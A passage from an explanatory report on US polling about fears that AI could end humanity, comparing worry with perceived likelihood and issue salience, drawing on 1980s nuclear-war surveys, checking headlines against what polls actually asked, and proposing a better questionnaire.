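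Religious belief may be another reason that worry and perceived likelihood differ, as the 2023 results for an act of God hinted. There is little evidence on this for AI. Travis M. found that people who described themselves as more spiritual were very slightly more concerned about AI, while religiosity had no clear effect. But that survey measured average concern about 16 issues and had no question about whether people expected God to end the world or to protect it.

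People could also find a likely disaster easy to ignore if it is far off. Pollsters could test this by putting a deadline in the worry question, as they have for nuclear war. After Russia invaded Ukraine, 69% of 2,538 American adults said they were extremely or somewhat concerned about a nuclear war within the next five years, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. A short deadline therefore doesn't prevent widespread concern when people think the danger is near. If pollsters asked how concerned people were about AI ending humanity within ten years, they could compare the answers with a likelihood figure for the same period, which most current comparisons don't do.

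### Nuclear war in the 1980s

The closest American precedent for these polls is Cold War research on nuclear war, in which pollsters asked about worry, likelihood and even the end of mankind.

| Group | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Male high-school seniors, 1982 | Worried often about the chance of nuclear war | 31% |
| Male high-school seniors, 1982 | Agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be mankind's fate in their lifetime | 35% |
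| California students, May 1983 | Worried or very worried about nuclear war | 58% |
| Adults, end of 1983 | Put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or higher | 52% |
| High-school juniors around Chicago, 1983–84 | Mentioned nuclear war or energy when asked about the world's problems | About 20% |
| High-school seniors, 1984 | Worried often or sometimes about the chance of nuclear war | 69% |

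The figure for adults comes from *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*. The 1984 figure for high school seniors comes from *High school seniors reporting that they worry about selected social problems* (1996), in the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics. The rest come from Beardslee.

Adults' answers depended heavily on the question. According to Fiske, about half of adults told Gallup in 1983 that a nuclear war within ten years was fairly or very unlikely. Yet 52% put the chance of a world war in the same period at 50% or more. The questions named different events, but large majorities also believed that any major war would be nuclear. Some who answered 50% may have meant only that they didn't know.

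Only about one in five of the Chicago students raised nuclear issues unprompted, and that count included nuclear energy as well as war. In other surveys that asked about nuclear war specifically, well over half of students said they worried about it at least sometimes. The students came from different places, so the difference is only a rough guide to the effect of prompting.

Surveys about nuclear war found the opposite gap from the one usually reported for AI. Adults in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and about 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor, yet most adults seldom worried about it. When researchers asked what emotions came to mind, however, the typical person reported fear, terror and worry. Answers about AI may likewise depend on whether a question asks about daily worry or about concern.

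Fiske doesn't think people were necessarily irrational. If ordinary citizens believed, perhaps correctly, that they could do nothing to prevent a war, they had little reason to keep thinking about it. She also warns researchers who study a danger against assuming that everyone else secretly shares their alarm.

Unlike the AI polls, the surveys of high-school seniors asked about both worry and belief every year, so changes in the two can be compared. In 1976, 23% of boys agreed that annihilation was probable in their lifetime, but only 7% worried often about nuclear war. By 1982 the shares were almost equal, because the odds of a boy worrying often had risen by a factor of 5.8 and the odds of his expecting annihilation by a factor of 1.8. Worry and belief can evidently change at very different rates, even when the same students are asked about both.

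The most worried students did not necessarily expect the worst, either. *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors* reports a very low correlation between despair and concern about nuclear war, both measured using this annual survey. More concerned students were more interested in government and more confident they could influence it.

In November 1983 millions of Americans watched *The Day After*, a television drama about the aftermath of a nuclear attack. People thought about nuclear war more often afterwards, whether or not they had seen the film, and some viewers became more worried. But studies found no real change in how likely people thought nuclear war was, and the extra attention faded after several weeks. The AI news of September 2026 could similarly have made people more worried without changing how likely they thought AI was to end humanity.

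Other parts of the nuclear precedent apply less well to AI. Americans knew that nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities, and they could describe blinding light, burning buildings and barren land. AI has never destroyed a city, and experts disagree about how it might end humanity, so people may find it harder to imagine something frightening. Adults' beliefs about nuclear war also differed little by age or politics, whereas concern about extinction from AI varies widely with both.

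The share of high-school seniors who worried often or sometimes about nuclear war fell from 69% to 22% between 1986 and 1996, as the Cold War ended and the Soviet Union broke up. AI has no single adversary whose collapse would convince people that the danger had passed.

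## Do worry and belief show up in priorities and policy views?

Few Americans rank AI among the issues that matter most to them, even among those who think it will probably end humanity. But large majorities, including many people who say they aren't worried, want AI companies to be more careful, so support for safety rules is a poor guide to how many people fear extinction.

### Do people who expect extinction rank AI higher?

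The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% called extinction from AI likely, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. According to Jain, the magazine's director of political data, exactly 25% of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two.

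About 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two issues (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5.5% of other voters (4 ÷ 73). Believing that AI will probably end humanity thus made little difference to whether a voter treated AI as a top issue.

Rounding could change this comparison a lot, because the 2% is a small difference between two rounded numbers. If each published figure could be off by half a point, the overlap could be from 1% to 3% of voters. The shares ranking AI in their top two could then range from 4% of believers and 7% of everyone else to 11% of believers and 3% of everyone else. If "exactly" a quarter means 25.0%, the range for believers narrows to between 6% and 9%. Even without rounding, the difference between 7% and 5.5% would be about the size of its margin of error.

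However the figures are rounded, about nine in ten believers left AI out of their top two. That share was bound to be high, because only 6% of all voters ranked AI in their top two. Even if all of those voters had expected extinction, they would have made up only 22% of believers (6 ÷ 27). If belief and priority were unrelated, 25.4% of voters (27% × 94%) would have expected extinction without ranking AI in their top two, which is almost exactly the share the poll found.

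A similar limit applies to worry. That spring, YouGov found that 45% of adult citizens were concerned about AI ending humanity. If 6% of all adult citizens ranked AI in their top two, at most 13% of those concerned could have done so.

The Argument went too far in its headline by claiming that these voters "don't care" about AI ending humanity. Someone whose top issues are prices and healthcare may well put AI third. The Argument's public article also paraphrases the likelihood question without mentioning a deadline, and a voter who expects extinction in a few centuries has little reason to rank AI above current grocery prices.

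Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. Voters in the poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but they did not oppose bans in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. He also expects opinion to change quickly if the danger becomes real, and compares it with abortion. Polls didn't show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights nationally, would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. If he is right, AI's low salience is a poor guide to how people would vote after an AI disaster, though he also says that anyone who claims to know the political implications is lying.

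### How salient is AI?

In July 2026, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults to name the most important problem facing the country. Less than 0.5% named the advancement of computers or technology, the category closest to AI. Between January and July, that category reached 1% only in April. Some people worried about AI may have said "jobs" instead, but only 1% of July's answers were about unemployment.

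*Survey Of 2,000 Registered Voters* (Napolitan News Service, 2026) asked an open question in June and got a similar result. AI was not among the 12 named categories of answer, although climate was, with 1%. AI's share was presumably tiny, and it can't have been more than the 6% who gave "other" answers.

Many more people express concern about AI when a pollster mentions it and lets them rate each issue separately. Half of the 5,062 adults in Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. More were very concerned about healthcare costs (69%) and housing costs (66%), and slightly fewer about people being unable to find work (48%).

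| Poll (2026) | What people did | AI's result | Highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, July | Named the country's most important problem | Under 0.5% | Government and poor leadership, 28% |
| The Argument, May–June | Named their two top issues | 6% | Not given in the public article |
| Pew Research Center, September–October | Rated their concern about each economic issue | 50% very concerned | Gas and energy prices, 74% |

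People answer Gallup's question with AI only if they think of it unprompted, and they can name it as a top issue only by leaving out another. They can rate AI on its own without doing either, so the 50% is not evidence that AI decides many people's votes. Pew also asked only about AI's role in the economy, which has little to do with extinction.

### Did salience rise after September 2026?

AI was becoming more important to voters before the September warnings. In spring 2026, Gizmodo reported that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues for voters but had risen more than any other. It is unclear whether it rose further in the autumn, because no pollster appears to have published AI's share on the same priority question for both before and after September.

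The midterm polls give indirect evidence. Kauno diena's *JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai*, a Lithuanian overview of the campaign, reports that a September poll by Emerson found AI regulation among the main factors in voters' decisions, along with jobs, immigration and the war with Iran. It also reports a Pew poll that asked voters to say in their own words what they most wanted to hear candidates for Congress discuss. About 29% named economic issues, and the next largest category was ethics in government at 9%, so at most 9% named AI.

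Voters were also paying more attention to other issues. In a poll described by Rowland (2026) in *Inflation Tops US Voter Concerns, National Debt Near The Bottom*, the share of registered voters who chose inflation as one of their top three issues rose from 37% in March to 41% in August and 46% in early October. However, the list they chose from grew from 19 issues to 21 after March. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) also reports a record share for inflation. The economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities in Gallup's October poll, according to Saad (2026) in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*. UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections* reports that 50% called the economy extremely important, 50% healthcare and 47% the Iran war.

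When prices rise, inflation can push AI out of a person's top two or three issues even if they have become more worried about AI. So the September news could still have had an effect even if the share of people naming AI stayed flat in the autumn.

Extinction from AI is at least as abstract as the national debt, which only 13% of voters put in their top three in a year when the government ran a deficit of $2 trillion. Karlyn Bowman, a scholar of public opinion whom Rowland quotes, says that everyone feels price increases, while the debt is abstract and people don't think about it in their daily lives.

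### Who thinks extinction should be a global priority?

Many more people endorse action against extinction from AI than name AI as a top issue. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked about the Center for AI Safety's statement, which lists extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An estimated 59% of adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. When the survey asked about support instead, 58% supported it and 22% opposed it.

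In the same survey, 68% of adults worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all in their daily lives. At least 27% (59 + 68 − 100) must therefore have agreed with the statement without worrying much, nearly half of those who agreed. Half of adults put the probability of extinction at about 15% or less, so at least 9% (59 + 50 − 100) gave an estimate that low and still agreed.

A YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute that summer found even more agreement, with 70% of voters thinking that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to Portfolio.hu's *Kiderült, mennyire rettegnek az emberek a mesterséges inelligenciától* (2023). The two polls had different samples and asked different questions beforehand, so the 11-point difference doesn't show that opinion changed.

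A majority of every age group agreed with the statement, but people aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree. In other surveys that spring, young adults were the most worried about AI ending humanity and the most likely to expect it. If worry or belief largely determined who agreed with the statement, young adults should have been the most likely to agree.

### Why some people disagree

People's reasons for disagreeing help to explain the age pattern. Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,101 new respondents for *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* and sorted by reason the written answers of the 342 who disagreed. An answer could count under more than one reason.

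| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities are more important | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Respondents with other priorities often chose climate change. Among the younger half of respondents, 43.3% mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of the older half. Young people may therefore have disagreed because they cared more about another danger, even if they also feared AI.

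Fewer than a quarter of those who disagreed wrote that AI wouldn't cause extinction. More may have thought so, because the researchers counted only what people stated explicitly. Among those who saw no threat yet, one person remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity. Another couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to transcribe text messages reliably.

Many people objected specifically to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics. They could still think AI is dangerous and want rules for it. One respondent who rejected the risk of extinction still wanted people to use AI carefully and monitor it. Disagreement with the statement is therefore a poor measure of opposition to precautions.

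The researchers did not weight this sample to match the population, and they warn that people may not know the real reasons for their opinions. The percentages are best read as a rough ranking of objections.

### What do Americans want done in 2026?

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of adults said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. In the same poll, 91% thought it very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails for AI.

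Quinnipiac also asked what American AI companies should do about the pace of development and offered four options. Of those surveyed, 30% wanted the companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The other 23% chose one of the two remaining options or gave no opinion.

Other polls also found wide support for slowing down, but how many people want to stop depends on how the poll defines stopping. In the Associated Press-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times covered, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Quinnipiac offered a much milder option, which was to stop only powerful systems, and only until someone could evaluate their safety.

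In an AI Policy Institute poll from summer 2023, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. This opinion predates the September 2026 warnings, though they may have strengthened it.

Support for safety standards extends beyond people concerned about human survival. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported safety standards, so at least 13% of adults supported the standards without saying they were concerned. That is nearly half of those who weren't concerned or gave no opinion. Strong worry also doesn't always lead to the strictest position. In the poll, 38% were very concerned but only 30% wanted to stop, so at least a fifth of the very concerned chose something else.

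People have many reasons besides extinction to want rules for AI. About eight in ten adults in the Associated Press-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone who distrusts those leaders may want independent standards to protect jobs or privacy.

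### Is support for caution cheap?

A small chance of disaster can justify precautions as well as worry. Most people presumably want inspectors to check airliners, although few expect their own flight to crash or would call aviation safety a top issue. On this view, it makes sense that many adults agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement without worrying much about AI or thinking extinction likely.

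Respondents may also approve of safety standards because agreeing in a survey doesn't require them to pay higher prices, wait longer for a new medicine or give up any other policy. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that people who agreed with the statement might not support the specific policies needed to act on it.

Some polls mention a drawback, but often one that respondents would barely notice. Quinnipiac, for example, told respondents that standards might slow AI development. If about two-thirds of adults think AI is developing too fast, many of them would consider a slowdown a benefit.

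The alternative in a poll question can also sound unattractive. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports a poll in which 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, while 23% chose developing it quickly and risking mistakes. Few people would risk mistakes unless they saw a large benefit in speed, and the question, as the article describes it, included no such benefit.

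Losing a race with another country is a more serious downside. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports a June 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution. In the poll, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to be first. But the careful option included keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so it offered more security as well as less speed.

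Most people in the September 2026 CBS News poll thought the United States needed to develop AI faster than China, but respondents also favoured slowing down. The United States could do both if China slowed down too, or if the American lead were large enough. The poll doesn't show which people would choose if the country couldn't do both.

There is good evidence that many people who aren't worried support precautions, but much weaker evidence on how much they would sacrifice for them. Pollsters could test this by asking about safety standards and randomly varying the sacrifice involved, such as a higher monthly bill or a year's delay to new medical treatments. If support stayed near 86% as the sacrifice grew, it would be hard to argue that people support safety standards only when they have to give up little.

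### Does worry or belief better predict policy views?

No published American survey appears to have compared worry about extinction with belief that it is likely as predictors of support for AI policies, voting or political action. Studies of other risks suggest that worry would be the better predictor, but most of those studies are about personal dangers such as skin cancer.

Most of the available cross-tabulations involve attitudes other than worry about extinction or belief that it is likely. CBS News found that concern about AI taking jobs was especially common among people who wanted the government to restrict AI. In an April 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities found that people's views on whether AI would do more good or harm were associated with their support for a pause and for regulation. Both results suggest that people base their policy views partly on how they expect AI to affect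 everyday life, but neither shows how much fear of extinction also influences those views.

Party differences are consistent with a link between worry and policy views. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to say that AI is developing too fast, and liberals are more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity. But people may take both their worry and their policy views from politicians they trust, in which case worry would predict policy views without causing them. Still, most Democrats and most Republicans want the government to keep AI under human control.

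Even people who are afraid may see nothing useful to do. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times article, said his main concern about AI was losing jobs, including his own. He also mentioned the killer robots in *The Terminator* and said he had no way to control how AI would develop. A voter who cared about extinction above everything else would have no obvious party to choose. Although 67% of adults disapprove of President Trump's handling of AI, few think either party would handle it better than the other.

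## Which claims about public alarm does each figure support?

Many headlines about these polls describe feelings or forecasts that the pollster didn't ask about. Questions about worry or likelihood don't measure how many people are frightened, what they want the government to do or how they will vote, but journalists, campaigners and sceptics have all cited these polls as if they did.

### Headlines and the questions behind them

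The technology news site Futurism ran an especially exaggerated headline about the Politico poll of September 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). The article relies on the poll's finding that 63% of adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

According to news reports, Politico asked people how large the risk was, not how they felt about it. People can call a risk moderate without being upset. The word "now" also implies that opinion has changed, which a single poll can't show. Landymore calls the 17% who thought destruction almost certain "quite fatalistic", but fatalism is the belief that nobody can prevent an outcome, and his article has no figures on that.

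In spring 2026, YouGov asked adult citizens to pick any words that described how they felt about advances in AI. Only 23% chose "scared", the same share as chose "hopeful". The most common choices were "cautious" (54%) and "concerned" (47%). Some of the 23% may have been scared of losing a job rather than of extinction, and some people who didn't choose the word may also have been scared. Still, "terrified" is stronger than "scared", and for most Americans to be terrified by September, fear would have had to rise enormously after April.

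"Fear" is a milder exaggeration. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, used it in its headline about the 63%. A reader who sees "fear" next to "end humanity" will probably imagine frightened people, although the word can mean only that something seems likely, as in "I fear it will rain". Talking Points Memo, a politics site, gives the Politico percentages correctly but treats them as a reminder of how deeply Americans dislike AI, with feelings "ranging from hate to fear". Those percentages come from a risk scale, which can't measure hate. The Express Tribune avoided the problem by writing that a majority "see risk".

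International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) replaced Quinnipiac's "concerned" with "fear" in its headline. The two words aren't interchangeable. When YouGov gave adults a list of feelings about AI, 47% chose "concerned" and 23% chose "scared", so at least 24% were concerned without calling themselves scared. Nearly half of Quinnipiac's 73% were only "somewhat" concerned. But Quinnipiac's own release also used the word "fear". In it, Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said the results showed a "fear of harm" from AI and its users.

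Headline writers have been reporting the belief that AI poses risks as fear for at least three years. HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity* covered a Reuters poll of 4,415 adults in which 61% said AI posed risks to humanity, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure.

Press reports have both understated and overstated the result of the October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll. The pollster's own table confirms the 53% in those reports and gives the wording. Yahoo/YouGov asked how likely people thought it was that several predictions would come true "at some point in the future", including "AI will destroy humanity". Some 20% called this very likely and 34% somewhat likely. Reports that 53% believe AI "could" destroy humanity understate the result, because "could" is weaker than "likely". The headline of Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* overstates it by claiming that most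 Americans think AI "will" destroy humanity one day, when most of the 53% called this only somewhat likely.

| Claim in the coverage | What respondents judged | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Most Americans are "terrified" of AI, or 63% "fear" it could end humanity | The size of the risk | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity |
| 73% "fear" AI could threaten human survival | Their concern about a potential threat | 73% are at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival |
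| Most Americans "fear" AI is a threat to humanity | Whether AI poses risks to humanity | 61% said in 2023 that AI posed risks to humanity |
| 53% believe AI "could" destroy humanity, or most think it "will" | The likelihood, with no deadline | 53% think it at least somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity at some point |

### Is public concern a mandate?

People who want to regulate or pause AI often cite these polls as evidence of public support. Common Dreams, for example, reported the 63% figure alongside a call from Senator Chris Van Hollen for mandatory safeguards and thorough testing. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill the same month to ban the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, according to Blaze Media.

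The argument for treating concern as a mandate is that if AI ended humanity, it would kill people who had never agreed to take the risk, so the public should have a say in whether companies take it. People can want protection from a disaster they think is unlikely, such as a plane crash. On this view, the worry figure matters more than the likelihood figure because it comes closer to showing whether people accept the risk.

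The weakness of this argument is that a government can't tell from people's concern which policy they want. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, but Landymore reports that only 48% wanted to pause AI development. So at least 15% of adults saw such a risk but didn't support a pause, which is about a quarter of those who saw it. Blaze Media reports that 31% wanted development to continue and 22% didn't know.

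Support for regulation in general also hides disagreement about the details. In YouGov's spring survey, 75% wanted more regulation of AI, including 48% who wanted much more. When YouGov asked whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws, 40% opposed the idea, 31% favoured it and 30% weren't sure. A politician on either side of that question could cite the 75%.

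Pollsters have asked directly whether people want government action on AI, so advocates don't need to infer it from worry. In early 2026, 65% of adults, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI. That is stronger evidence of public support for new rules than any figure about worry, though it doesn't show which rules people would accept.

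Campaigners sometimes treat worry and belief as the same thing. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, collects survey results on a web page titled *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*. A 2024 version of the page opens with the question of how much ordinary people and experts worry about AI risks, but the first results below it are experts' probability estimates. In a 2022 survey, for instance, AI researchers put the chance of extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction at 14% on average, with a median of 5%. These estimates don't measure how worried the researchers were, and they don't include the public's views.

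The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) presents a survey of 2,000 adults that the institute commissioned from the firm Bryson Gillette, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The firm says all respondents were randomly selected, but it reached some through an online panel that may have been opt-in.

Some advocates doubt that worry about extinction will turn into political pressure. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that the public must demand action on AI, but that talking directly about existential risk won't build the movement needed. If that is right, a high worry figure may show only that people agree with a warning, and campaigners would do better to talk about harms people can already see.

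### Leading questions, invented opinions and low salience

Critics of YouGov's first poll in April 2023 said its question about a pause was leading. It told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter in favour and didn't mention any opposition. YouGov tested this in its second poll by dividing respondents into three groups. Support for a pause was 58% among those who read no background, 61% among those who read only about the letter and 60% among those who read arguments from both sides.

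The wording therefore made little difference, but with about 330 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 7 points, so the test could have missed a modest effect. Rethink Priorities found less support for a pause that month, but respondents still favoured one by 51% to 25%.

A more serious objection is that polls about extinction collect pseudo-opinions, which critics say won't influence how people vote or which leaders they trust.

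The Yahoo/YouGov poll offers some support for this. From the same list of predictions, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it. At least 24% must have called both likely, although the two predictions are hard to reconcile, even if they don't strictly contradict each other.

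Just before this list, the pollster had asked whether AI's effect on humanity would be mostly positive or mostly negative. Only 47% answered "mostly negative", so at least 6% thought AI likely to destroy humanity but didn't expect its effect on humanity to be mostly negative. Most of them probably hadn't thought hard about either answer, though a few may have expected great benefits before the disaster. The earlier question had a "not sure" option, which 13% chose, but the list of predictions had none, so undecided people had to call the destruction of humanity either likely or unlikely.

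One reply is that most people have no settled beliefs about most policy questions, so AI is not a special case. Answers that people make up on the spot may also show how they would react if the issue became prominent. This is a reasonable defence of asking the question, but it makes the answers a weak forecast of future opinion and doesn't support the claim that the public is alarmed today.

Critics who point to AI's low salience can also overstate their case. Jain writes that many voters see AI as dangerous but that "almost no one seems too concerned about it". Like Landymore, he infers a feeling from a question about something else, in this case how voters ranked issues. But two months earlier, 45% of adult citizens told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity.

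Low salience can also change quickly after a crisis, as Jain argues with the example of abortion. Public feeling about AI has already changed quickly once. The share of adults who told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% by August 2023. ChatGPT, which introduced many Americans to this kind of AI, came out at the end of November 2022.

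But Pew measured concern rather than priority. The share then stayed between 50% and 52% until June 2026, through nearly three more years of AI news. The rise shows that a new development can change many people's minds within months, but not that the next crisis will do so or that the people it alarms will vote differently.

### Selective quotation works both ways

Citing only worry figures makes Americans seem to expect AI to end humanity. Many of the 46% who were concerned in April 2023 didn't expect extinction even within fifty years, unless that month's separate surveys on concern and expectation reached very different people. The 73% in Quinnipiac's poll is even easier to misuse because it is only about a potential threat to survival.

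Citing only the 9% who thought extinction at least moderately likely within ten years is just as misleading, because it makes the public sound indifferent. In the same survey, 51% supported a pause, so at least 42% of adults (51 − 9) wanted a pause without thinking extinction even moderately likely within ten years. With the fifty-year figure of 22%, the minimum is still 29%. The 9% figure is also more than three years old.

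Rethink Priorities published the 9% and 22% under a headline about majority support for regulating AI. Readers would have needed both the headline and the 9% to see that most people supported regulation but few expected extinction soon.

AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) gives a short, fair summary. It reports that concern and support for regulation were high, but that fewer than 1% of people named AI as the most important political issue, and that people worried more about nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. It also reports that most people supported pausing some AI development but did not support banning it.

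### Which measure does each claim need?

| Claim | Measure it needs | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| "Americans are afraid" | How often people feel afraid of extinction from AI, and how strongly | Only for AI in general. In 2026, 23% were scared by advances in AI, and in 2023 about 28% had at least a fair amount of daily worry about its negative effects. |
| "Americans expect extinction" | A likelihood question with a deadline | Only from 2023, when 9% called it at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within fifty. The polls of 2025 and 2026 had no deadline. |
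| "Americans think it possible" | A question that lets people answer "impossible" or "no risk" | Yes. In the Politico poll, 78% saw at least a very small risk and 7% saw none. |
| "Americans want action" | Questions about specific policies and what they would cost | Partly. Large majorities want more regulation and independent safety standards, but few polls mention a serious cost. |
| "Americans will vote on it" | A ranking of issues, and a test of whether a candidate's position on AI changes votes | Only the ranking, in which 6% put AI among their two top issues. |

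The claim that Americans think extinction is possible has the best support of the five. It is also the weakest claim, because people can think extinction is possible without worrying about it, expecting it or wanting the government to act.

### A better set of questions

One survey could provide most of what is missing and measure the gap between worry and belief properly. It would ask the same people all of these questions:

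1. What do you think is the most important problem facing the country? (People answer in their own words.)
2. What, if anything, do you think could bring about the end of humanity? (People again answer in their own words.)
3. How worried, if at all, are you that AI will end humanity within the next fifty years?
4. How likely do you think it is that AI will end humanity within the next fifty years?
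5. How worried are you that nuclear war will end humanity within the next fifty years, and how likely do you think that is? (These are two separate questions.)
6. In the past month, how often have you felt afraid that AI would end humanity?

The two open questions have to come first, because people can't name AI unprompted once the pollster has mentioned it. The second has a precedent in a British study by Rethink Priorities, in which people named threats themselves. The researchers concluded that AI was not a wholly niche concern but troubled the public much less than nuclear weapons or climate change.

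The pollster would then choose at random whether each person answered about worry or likelihood first, and about AI or nuclear war first. Comparing the two groups would show whether people feel they have to make their second answer match their first. With 1,000 respondents in each group, the margin of error for that comparison would be about 4 points before weighting. Half of the respondents should also see the answer options in reverse order, in case people favour the first one they read. Pew does something similar when it asks whether AI will lead to more jobs or fewer.

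Fifty years is a useful deadline because Rethink Priorities used it in 2023. If the new survey also used that poll's verbal scale, from "not at all likely" upwards, readers could compare the results with Rethink Priorities' 22%. The pollster should also ask for a percentage, to find out what people mean by "moderately likely".

The comparison with nuclear war is meant to show whether the gap between worry and expectation has anything to do with AI. Suppose the share of people who worried that AI would end humanity was 25 percentage points higher than the share who expected it to. If the gap for nuclear war was also 25 points, the most likely explanation would be how people answer questions about extinction of any kind. If it was only 5 points, something about AI would have to explain the difference.

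The pollster should also publish a cross-tabulation of worry and likelihood. Suppose that 45% are worried about extinction from AI and 20% think it likely. Either of these publics would fit those totals:

| Invented result | Worried and think it likely | Worried only | Think it likely only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who expects extinction is worried | 20% | 25% | 0% | 55% |
| Most who expect extinction aren't worried | 5% | 40% | 15% | 40% |

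The gap is 25 points in both rows. In the first row, everyone who expects extinction is worried, and they make up a minority of the worried group. In the second, three-quarters of those who expect extinction aren't worried at all, and a campaign that tried to mobilise them would need to find out why. With 2,000 respondents, the margin of error for the gap, before weighting, would be about 2 points in the first row and 3 in the second.

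A pollster who repeated the whole set of questions after a major AI accident could also see whether worry, belief and salience rose together. If many more people mentioned AI in response to the first open question while the likelihood answers stayed the same, AI would have become a political issue without more people expecting it to end humanity.
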